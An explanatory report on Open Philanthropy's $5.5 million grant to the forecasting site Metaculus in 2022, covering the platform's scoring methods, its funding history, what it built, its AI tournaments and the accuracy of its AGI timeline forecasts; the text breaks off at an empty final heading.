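# Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to Metaculus in 2022 and what it produced

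## The 2022 grant and the funding before and after it

Metaculus is a website on which people enter probabilities for future events, such as an election result, the spread of a disease or the arrival of a new technology. It combines their entries into a single forecast and scores each person once the outcome is known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI and other technologies. In May 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $5.5 million grant to Metaculus.

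Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, "recommends" grants because it advises donors on where to give. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, more than in any earlier year, and the Metaculus award was less than 1% of that total. But the award was 55 times the only previous payment Metaculus had received from Open Philanthropy.

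### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer. Metaculus staff write many of the questions, but any registered user can propose one, according to the Metaculus FAQ. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording. They mainly require that readers be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies the terms. For example, a question about the United States' score in a named freedom index for 2050 meets this requirement, but "When will the United States collapse?" does not. Once forecasting has begun, only administrators can change the text. They avoid changing the resolution criteria where they can, because people who forecast based on the old meaning could lose points.

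Forecasters enter a single probability on a yes-or-no question. On a question about a number or a date, they draw a probability distribution over a range, so a forecast of when something will happen is a spread of possible dates with a median and quartiles. If the range has an open end, they can also place some probability beyond it. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the last date on its scale.

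Metaculus resolves a question when events have met the criteria or have conclusively failed to meet them. If the available information does not show what happened, Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question's wording does not cover them, it annuls the question, an option it introduced in April 2023. For questions that it considers potentially among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome. It also concedes that good questions are harder to write about the more distant future. This difficulty applies directly to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, where people disagree about what would count.

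Journalists and researchers who cite Metaculus usually quote its Community Prediction, the combined forecast on a question. Metaculus keeps only each forecaster's latest entry, numbers these entries from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and gives each a weight of e^√n. The Community Prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. With 100 forecasters, the newest entry weighs about 8,100 times as much as the oldest, and the ten newest together have about 43% of the weight. To move the result substantially, roughly the square root of the number of forecasters (ten in this example) must therefore enter or revise a forecast.

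Using a median limits the effect of outliers. In an example from the FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. A plain average would be 53%. If the lowest forecast dropped to 1%, the median would stay at 60%, while the average would fall to 47%.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The Community Prediction also excludes bots, programs that use a language model to research and answer questions without human help, unless a label on the question indicates otherwise.

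Nobody buys or sells anything in this process. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* contrasts the company on this point with prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where participants stake money. Metaculus forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. For selected projects, the company also recruits and pays Pro Forecasters, who have a strong record and explain their reasoning clearly. They must normally have forecast on at least 75 resolved questions over a year or more.

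### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration and the Brier score are the usual measures of how good such forecasts are. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

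Suppose a forecaster enters 70% on each of ten questions, and seven of the events happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is (7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 3 × (0.7 − 0)²) / 10 = 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster who enters 90% on the seven events that happen and 10% on the other three scores 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The first forecaster's answers are not much more useful than that, because they did not separate the events that happened from those that did not.

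For questions that resolved in 2021, the year before the large grant, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction. A more elaborate model that weighted each user individually, which Metaculus retired in November 2024, scored 0.107, so the Community Prediction's simple median was almost as accurate. A score of 0.108 is far better than chance, but comparing it with Brier scores from other sites or years requires care because easy questions lower everyone's score.

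Metaculus ranks its forecasters with logarithmic scores rather than the Brier score. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that these are based on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This rule severely penalizes misplaced certainty. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. Like the Brier score, it is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by entering what they believe.

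### The grant of May 2022

Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) gives the award date as May 2022. Gaia Dempsey, then Metaculus's chief executive, announced the grant on 28 July 2022 in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in three sentences. It said the money was to improve Metaculus's "forecasting platform and service offerings", and that it expected the result to help itself, its grantees and many others plan better in the fields it ranked highest, such as reducing extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. It also placed the grant within its work on global catastrophic risks and mentioned its earlier support.

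The page gives no budget or spending period for the grant. It also contains no targets, such as for the number of forecasters, the accuracy of the forecasts or their use by decision-makers, and no later evaluation. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the money Open Philanthropy meant for engineers and how much for forecasters or prizes, or what result it would have considered a failure.

Open Philanthropy may well have had such expectations in private. A month after the award, Prieto (2022) wrote in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that the organization's staff often attach probabilities to a grant's possible results while investigating it, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. Checking any such forecasts about Metaculus would be the most direct test of whether the grant met its purpose, but none appear on the grant page.

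It is also somewhat unclear how strictly the grant's purpose limited what Metaculus could spend the money on. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Platform Development", whereas Dempsey, in *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, called it a "core funding grant" to expand the organization's work. Core funding ordinarily supports an organization as a whole. If the $5.5 million went into a general budget with other income, it helped pay for nearly everything Metaculus did in the following period, and no single feature or tournament can be traced to it with confidence.

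Dempsey also reported that Metaculus became a public benefit corporation shortly after the grant, meaning a for-profit company whose charter commits it to stated public benefits. Such a company can both take grants and sell services, which makes it harder to tell who funds it.

### Open Philanthropy's five awards

In July 2025 the grants database of Open Philanthropy listed five awards to Metaculus, which add up to about $11.9 million.

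| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Work on forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Forecasting platform and services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Online forecasting platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Online forecasting platform |
| 2024 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with humans |
| **Total** | **$11,882,400** | |

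The first payment was a contract for work, not a grant. According to Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, recommended it, and it was made under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. The funder's interest in AI therefore preceded the large platform grants by almost three years.

Open Philanthropy gave a slightly fuller reason for the 2023 grant than it had for the 2022 one. It expected more accurate and better calibrated forecasts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, which would help organizations in those fields make better decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) repeats this reasoning almost word for word, adding only that Metaculus had a strong track record and offered forecasting services directly to organizations. Neither explanation mentions anything the previous grant had achieved, beyond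 that general remark about the track record.

The three platform grants account for about 95% of the total. They came roughly a year apart, and each was smaller than the last. Open Philanthropy did not publish how long each grant was meant to last, so it is unclear whether yearly support also fell.

Open Philanthropy awarded the $532,400 through a call for projects that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. The money came from the AI risk programme rather than the forecasting programme, so Metaculus could get funding from Open Philanthropy both as a forecasting platform and as a place to measure what AI systems can do.

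### Was Open Philanthropy the main funder?

Open Philanthropy is by far Metaculus's largest known donor, accounting for about 92% of all known grant money. The other grants on record total about $1.07 million: about $300,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2021, $20,000 from the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and $750,000 in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes panels of evaluators to advise the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving.

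The most recent of these sums is the least certain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the $750,000 as general support for Metaculus, with $65,000 of it awarded in advance, but says Tallinn might not finalize every recommendation. Excluding the full $750,000 would raise Open Philanthropy's share to about 97%.

Before the 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy had given Metaculus $100,000, a third of what the EA Infrastructure Fund had given. Open Philanthropy became the main donor with that grant, in May 2022, and cannot be credited with building the site that existed before then.

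It is harder to establish whether Open Philanthropy was also the main source of Metaculus's income, because Metaculus earns money as well. It hires out its Pro Forecasters and charges organizations for separate versions of the site where they can ask private questions. In a review of its work since mid-2024, Metaculus (2025) named the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and the charity evaluator GiveWell among its collaborators, but it gave no income figures and did not say which of them had paid. Earned income and unrecorded donations would have had to exceed $10.8 million between 2019 and 2025 to bring Open Philanthropy's share below half. That seems unlikely for an organization of this kind, but the published figures do not rule it out.

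Open Philanthropy also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the political scientist best known for studying what makes some forecasters better than others. It recommended $6.3 million for the institute in December 2022, for research on forecasting methods and a new platform of its own, and another $10.1 million in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025). Together these grants exceed the awards to Metaculus by about $4.5 million.

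In both cases Open Philanthropy said the money would cover three years, which it did not say of the Metaculus grants. It also described the research in more detail, including work on how to forecast existential risks and on early warning signs. The institute secured three years of support in early 2025, while the July 2025 list shows no platform grant to Metaculus after April 2024. Open Philanthropy may have shifted its priority from a public website towards research, though it did not describe its funding in those terms.

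### The Forecasting Fund opens and closes

Open Philanthropy had no forecasting programme when it made the 2022 grant. The AI governance team under Luke Muehlhauser handled grants of this kind (Tereick, 2024). Benjamin Tereick joined in August 2023 to lead the forecasting work, and by January 2024 the forecasting team consisted of him and Javier Prieto, both full-time. On 19 February 2024, Tereick announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become an official focus area.

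The team's stated goal was to improve high-stakes decisions, either by persuading decision-makers to use forecasts or by supplying forecasts that could plausibly change their choices. Tereick acknowledged that the team did not yet know which type of project was most promising. By then Open Philanthropy had already recommended $8.6 million for Metaculus, so most of the money came before the programme that might have been expected to justify it. The April 2024 grant came two months after the announcement.

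The programme's last large initiative shifted its focus to automation. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving planned to spend around $8–10 million on AI systems that forecast or support sound reasoning, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It expected AI forecasters to match or outperform the best human forecasters soon, which would make forecasts much cheaper to produce. It cited Metaculus's AI tournaments as existing work in the field and asked anyone proposing a new test of accuracy to make a strong case that the test would improve on them.

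Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving added a notice that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, as the programme was by then called. It said it would still assess proposals already submitted but expected to support fewer of them than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026, a little over two years after forecasting became a focus area. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in its closing notice. It continues to make what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

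## What Metaculus built with the money: staff, software and AI tournaments

The closest thing to a public account of how Metaculus used the $5.5 million is Dempsey's year-end letter. She described new staff, software and contests but gave no spending figures, so the only evidence linking each of these to the grant is what people said at the time and when things happened.

### Hiring and prizes in 2022

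Hiring is most clearly linked to the grant. Dempsey wrote that the grant was meant to expand Metaculus's work, and that the company, given this "mandate to expand", then focused on recruiting. Its headcount doubled during 2022. It formed leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design teams, although some of the engineers did not start until early 2023. In the September 2022 issue of his *Forecasting Newsletter*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere described a growing team of 12 and wrote that Metaculus was "presumably" using the grant to enlarge it.

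Prizes were a small part of the cost. Metaculus launched 13 tournaments in 2022 with prizes totaling $77,500, equal to 1.4% of the grant. Two contests seem to account for more than half of the prize money. One was a $25,000 biosecurity tournament with two US policy organizations, the Institute for Progress and Guarding Against Pandemics. In the other, Metaculus offered $20,000 for forecasts and comments on thirty statistics from the website Our World in Data. Salaries cost far more. A staff of 12 would cost $1.8 million a year, assuming $150,000 per person.

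Not everything Metaculus did that year resulted from the grant. The company opened a tournament on the war in Ukraine 48 hours after the invasion in February, three months before the award. Dempsey also said the company recruited over 30 candidates as Pro Forecasters because of the war.

Only the timing suggests a link between the grant and Metaculus's change of legal form, too. In announcing that it had become a public benefit corporation, Metaculus said the change reflected the nature of its work with nonprofits, public agencies and academics. Its charter commits it to fostering the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers, informing the decisions of organizations that serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts. Metaculus promised to report on these commitments every year, but they are so broad that almost anything it already did would satisfy them.

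In his *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*, Sempere compared the grant with the $8 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the parent body of INFER, a rival forecasting platform run by a laboratory at the University of Maryland. He saw Metaculus use its grant to hire people he knew of, create teams and hold more contests, but he could not see what the larger sum had changed at INFER, where prizes remained small.

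Sempere suggested several innocent explanations. INFER's infrastructure and reports might cost that much, the university might take a large share, or the laboratory might be spending slowly. The $8 million may also have covered two platforms for two years. INFER was also planning an internal site for the US government, which could cost a lot without being publicly visible. Sempere acknowledged that he paid less attention to INFER's part of forecasting.

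His comparison is good evidence that the Metaculus grant had effects an informed outsider could notice within months. It is weaker evidence about value for money, because a government site could be more useful than a public contest without him noticing it. He also said that Manifold Markets, another forecasting site, had been built with about $1 million.

### The AI forecasting team

Metaculus announced its AI forecasting team and its new legal form in the same post in autumn 2022. It promoted Lawrence Phillips, a senior machine learning engineer, to lead the team and advertised for two analysts and another engineer. According to a Metaculus job advertisement, the team would keep the company's AI data and analyses up to date, write forecasting questions, run tournaments and work with Pro Forecasters. It would also build quantitative models to produce forecasts on "an enormous set of questions"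 about the path of AI, and share the results with researchers and decision-makers.

The published work that can be traced to the team is more modest. Will Aldred, its research analyst, co-wrote Metaculus's 2023 study of its own record on 152 resolved AI questions. The study was a response to a claim that Metaculus's yes-or-no AI forecasts were close to chance. Aldred's two co-authors worked in other parts of the company.

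Aldred also prepared questions for a series called Future of AI, which opened on 31 January 2024. The questions covered frontier AI models, AI companies' safety teams and the EU's AI Act. Metaculus explained at the launch that they came from a longer list by the consultancy Arb Research. In its *Long list of AI questions*, Arb had recommended that Open Philanthropy put the questions into forecasting and research projects. The series therefore closely matched the funder's interests, but it fell far short of the large modelling effort described in the job advertisement.

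By then the team had lost its leader. In August 2023, less than a year after the announcement, Phillips and Dan Schwarz founded FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, according to a Lifeboat Foundation biography. Schwarz had been Metaculus's chief technology officer. FutureSearch's staff page lists five more former Metaculus employees, including its director of engineering, its director of forecasting and Peter Mühlbacher, one of Aldred's co-authors.

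Open Philanthropy later funded the new company too. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting* records a $606,600 grant for a public test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. The grant came from the same call for proposals as Metaculus's $532,400 award for comparing language models with human forecasters. The departures were a setback if Open Philanthropy wanted a lasting team at Metaculus, but they may have done little harm if its aim was to strengthen the field of AI forecasting.

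### New software and scores

The grant's stated purpose was to improve the platform, and Metaculus rewrote nearly all of its software in 2022. Dempsey did not say when the work began, so some of it may have preceded the award. New features that year included question groups, which show forecasts of the same quantity for several dates on one chart, and private spaces for organizations.

In early 2023 Metaculus added conditional pairs, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and how likely it is if the other does not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example about search engines. Forecasters put the chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 at 56% if Microsoft's Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. A reader who gives Bing a 25% chance of reaching 5% can combine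 the two figures:

0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 44% = 47%

This is the overall chance of Alphabet's fall. The gap of 12 percentage points shows that forecasters thought the two events were related, but not that they expected Bing's growth to cause the fall, since some third factor could drive both. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so if Bing misses 5%, the 56% forecast is never tested. Metaculus later extended the format to questions about numbers and dates.

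In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its old points with two scores:

- **The Baseline score** compares a forecast with chance. A forecaster's total is the sum over all questions, so it rewards people who answer many.
- **The Peer score** compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, where the average is always 0. The leaderboard uses each person's average, so someone who researches a few questions deeply can rank highly.

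If everyone forecasts 95% on an event that then happens, they all earn a high Baseline score because the question was easy, and a Peer score of 0 because nobody did better than the others. Metaculus explains that both scores average a forecaster's performance over the life of the question, so being right early earns more than being right only on the last day. Metaculus also introduced medals for accuracy, comments and question writing, with gold for the top 1% in each category.

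One reader objected that anybody could earn Baseline points by copying the Community Prediction on every question. Metaculus agreed that this would earn a high score, but said that hiding the Community Prediction when a question first opens reduced the problem, and that it would watch for copying. A high place on the Baseline leaderboard is therefore weaker evidence of individual skill than a high place on the Peer leaderboard.

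Deger Turan succeeded Dempsey as chief executive in April 2024. He had been president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed software to help officials understand the views of underserved communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Vehbi Deger Turan*. In June, Turan (2024) announced that Metaculus would publish its source code. The company had kept the code private partly because forecasters might find ways to exploit the scoring system, but the new scores had by then run for some time without trouble. Turan wanted researchers to test their own methods of combining forecasts, and nonprofits to run private versions of the site. He kept the option of selling closed products to businesses.

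Metaculus rewrote the whole site again for the open-source release, which it announced in October with *Metaculus Is Open Source* (2024), so probably little of the code from 2022 survived. Open Philanthropy had also made two more platform grants by then, so at most part of the result can be credited to the 2022 grant.

A developer of other open-source forecasting tools doubted that outsiders would use the code, because such a large program is hard to install or take apart. The early evidence is mixed. Metaculus (2025) reported that by February 2025 a third of code contributors came from outside the company and a dozen organizations had copied the code. But copying the code is much easier than running a forecasting site with it, and Metaculus mentioned only enquiries about running one.

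The same update introduced indexes, which combine several narrow questions to address one that is too vague to resolve. The first was about how ready the world is for AGI. Each question in an index has a weight and a direction, which determine how much a change in its forecast raises or lowers the index. The result depends heavily on who chooses the questions and weights.

### Tournaments on AI

Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus's largest early AI tournament under the $100,000 contract of 2019, not the 2022 grant. It also paid another forecasting company, Hypermind, $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament. The questions covered computing hardware, AI performance on standard tests (benchmarks), research trends and economic effects. Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, with $43,500 for accurate forecasts and the rest for essays.

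*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so the forecasts showed no overall bias towards faster or slower progress.

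Accuracy was poor. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which 0 means no better than spreading probability evenly over the range, and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 30% of them did no better than an even spread. The questions may have been harder, or they may have attracted less effort despite the prizes. Prieto also doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. One set, for example, was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

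The later tournaments took place after the grant, but Metaculus did not say that the grant funded them. It may have helped pay for the staff and software that supported them.

Metaculus opened *Chinese AI Chips*, a set of 27 forecasting questions with no prize money, in December 2023. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote the questions to support the institute's research and inform US policy. They covered, for instance, how much of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would come from China. Some may not resolve until 2033.

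A related question, Metaculus' *Large Chinese Order of US AI Chips* (2024), opened on the day the tournament's second round began. The question was whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. Only 29 people took part, and the Community Prediction was 50% when the question resolved yes. The Community Prediction's Baseline score was −11.3, slightly worse than chance, but its Peer score of 4.0 was slightly better than the average participant's. Policymakers would have learned nothing from this forecast, though one question is far too few to judge the tournament.

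In June 2025 Metaculus opened a tournament on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which leads to very rapid progress and an arms race between the United States and China. ChristianWilliams (2025) explained in *Forecast AI 2027* that the questions would test the scenario's claims about AI abilities, international rivalry and government oversight. He announced no sponsor or prizes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors advised on the questions, which should help the questions match the scenario's claims. FutureSearch, the company founded by former Metaculus staff, had contributed to the scenario. The tournament's main test is still to come, because the scenario's decisive events fall in 2027 and later.

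In 2026 Metaculus opened another tournament on how AI will change employment, this time with $35,000 in prizes. Its 93 questions cover topics such as the number of software developers in the United States and the unemployment rate of new graduates. Metaculus will pay $10,000 of the prize money in 2031 and $20,000 in 2036, because those prizes depend on the outcomes. The remaining $5,000 is for well-reasoned comments posted before September 2026, whether or not they prove correct. This encourages participants to explain their reasoning now, so readers can use it before the outcomes are known.

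## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive: definitions, accuracy and use

Metaculus's best-known AI forecasts estimate when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. The two forecasting questions opened in January and August 2020, about two years before the $5.5 million grant, so Open Philanthropy's money helped maintain these forecasts but did not create them. "The Metaculus AGI date" is ambiguous unless the question is specified, since the two medians were more than five years apart in October 2025.

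### What each question requires

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted question 3479 on 18 January 2020. (The username presumably belongs to the co-founder Anthony Aguirre.) In the version that appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it, at the level of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
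- score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema test, which checks whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out four specialized programs joined together. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. The 2023 text allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but Metaculus has since removed that limit.

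Question 5121, on general AI, sets a much higher bar. It opened on 23 August 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The forecasting site Manifold copied the criteria for a market of its own, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Here the system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately ask questions that are hard for a machine;
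- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions from many academic subjects, known as MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

Metaculus later dropped the 75% minimum, which does not appear in the March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. This made the criteria slightly easier to meet, so forecasts from before and after the change are not strictly about the same event.

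Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree about the weakly general question, its author and two AI experts vote. A committee of the same kind can also resolve the general question on its own judgement.

### How one test can hold up the date

A system has to pass all four tests, so it meets the definition only once it can pass the hardest one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will pass any given test by 2030. If the four results are independent, the chance that it will pass them all is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%. If AI is certain to pass three of the tests and has a 40% chance of passing the fourth, the chance that it will pass them all is 40%, and the forecast depends only on the fourth test.

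In question 5121, that test is probably the model car. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis from early 2025, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on the exam questions, close to the required average, while robotics lagged behind. It also pointed out that an AI system might be able to do every purely intellectual task a person can before any system meets the robotics requirement. AGI would then exist by many definitions, but the question would still be open.

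In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the time between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Added to the weakly general median of September 2027, that puts superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI (question 5121). Medians from separate questions do not add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, superintelligence coming before general AI makes more sense if many forecasters see question 5121 as partly about robots.

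It is less clear which of the four requirements in question 3479 will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (May 2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. The Loebner Prize itself may never show whether a machine has passed. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous in March 2025. Another test of the same standard would meet the criteria, but it has to be organized, and a machine also has to be tested on the Atari game.

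AI developers may have little reason to do either. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by September 2026. Yet Question 3479, which requires only good SAT mathematics, was still open that autumn. The question could therefore resolve late because nobody had run the tests, even if a system could have passed them.

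### How the medians have moved

In July 2023 The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The later figures in this table come from copies of Metaculus's pages, including *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The ranges, where known, contain the middle half of the probability.

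| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI (question 3479) |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |

The general question has followed a different path:

| Date of the forecast | General AI (question 5121) |
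|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| July–October 2026 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Between 2020 and 2023, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier, though these figures do not show how much of the change came before the May 2022 grant. The median date of January 2026 then passed without the question resolving. That alone is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because a median gives the event an even chance of coming after that date.

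The general median moved more than three years later during 2025 and then most of the way back in 2026. The spread is at least as informative as the median, and an organization that plans only for the median date ignores it. In the latest figures, the median is November 2030, but forecasters put a 25% chance on dates before March 2028 and another 25% on dates after October 2036.

A good forecaster should revise a forecast substantially when the news is surprising, as the AI news between 2020 and 2023 was, so a large revision is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. But the 25-year change means that the 2020 median was a poor guide to what the same site would show three years later, and today's medians could move again.

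Some of the movement may also have little to do with news. The Community Prediction gives recent entries so much weight that, with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 or so account for about half of the total. If a few dozen people who expect earlier dates happen to update in the same month, the median can shift even though most forecasters have not changed their minds.

### How accurate are Metaculus's AI forecasts?

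Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until the question resolves, so the evidence on accuracy comes from other AI questions. In the most complete study, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), Metaculus staff Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred scored the Community Prediction on 152 resolved questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, it had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

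For the other 88 questions, about numbers and dates, they used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a forecast range as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("Will the value be below 10? Below 11?") and averages their Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range. The authors calculated that the probability that luck explained this advantage was below 0.1%.

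The critic they were answering had found a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller sample of yes-or-no questions. In their simulation, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions had close to even odds. That is a good answer to the charge of guesswork, but the forecasts were still not very informative, since 0.207 is only 17% better than the score from always saying 50%. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which used data from March 2023, found that the Community Prediction scored 0.126 across all subjects, about 50% better than always saying 50%. The AI forecasts may have scored worse because AI questions are harder.

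The results are weaker for forecasts made further ahead of resolution. In a breakdown of Metaculus's public track record from about the same time, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.198 on 46 AI questions at resolution, 0.240 on 21 questions six months earlier and 0.254 on 13 questions a year earlier. The last score is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. On the same 13 questions, the model that weighted each user individually scored 0.107, so some forecasters seem to have known more than the median forecast reflected. Thirteen questions are too few to be sure of either result, and only one AI question had a forecast from three years before resolution.

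Questions that run for many years are rare on every subject. In the same breakdown, only eight questions had a forecast from five years before resolution. When Rethink Priorities studied long-range forecasts, it found more useful data on PredictionBook, another forecasting site, because Metaculus had few resolved questions with horizons over five years.

Prieto scored 69 questions from the tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He found no clear loss of accuracy at longer horizons, but these were only about two years, compared with less than a year for the shorter ones. He also looked at a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, for which Metaculus had recruited top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score on 11 numerical questions was 1.77, compared with 0.70 in the tournament (higher is better). Selecting the forecasters may have improved the scores,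 or the questions may have been easier.

Accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to accuracy on AGI dates. Forecasters can often predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a recent trend, and they soon find out whether they were right. The answers to the AGI questions depend on whether trends continue for years, whether abilities appear in the expected order and how people interpret the criteria. Forecasters also have less incentive to work carefully on these questions because they may wait years for a score. Each question will also produce only one result, which is not enough to show whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

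Mühlbacher and his co-authors accepted part of this, writing that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. They said forecasters could get the timing of AGI wrong, for example, by misjudging an underlying factor such as access to hardware.

### Too fast or too slow?

Anyone who wants to adjust the AGI medians for past errors needs to know whether forecasters tended to expect progress too soon or too late. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a 2021 study of 64 questions, found weak and inconclusive signs that they expected it too soon. In the tournament that Prieto scored, forecasters erred in both directions.

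More recent studies, none of which used Metaculus forecasts, mostly show people underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a tournament on existential risk. Participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records on other subjects, underestimated it more than most. The institute also found that accuracy on these short-term questions was little help in judging whose long-term forecasts to trust.

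Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. There are exceptions. In a 2025 survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue.

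Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, although Todd says nearly everyone underestimated progress in that period. Moving the date back was probably a mistake for mathematics and programming, but it may still prove right for the task of assembling a model car.

### Who uses the forecasts

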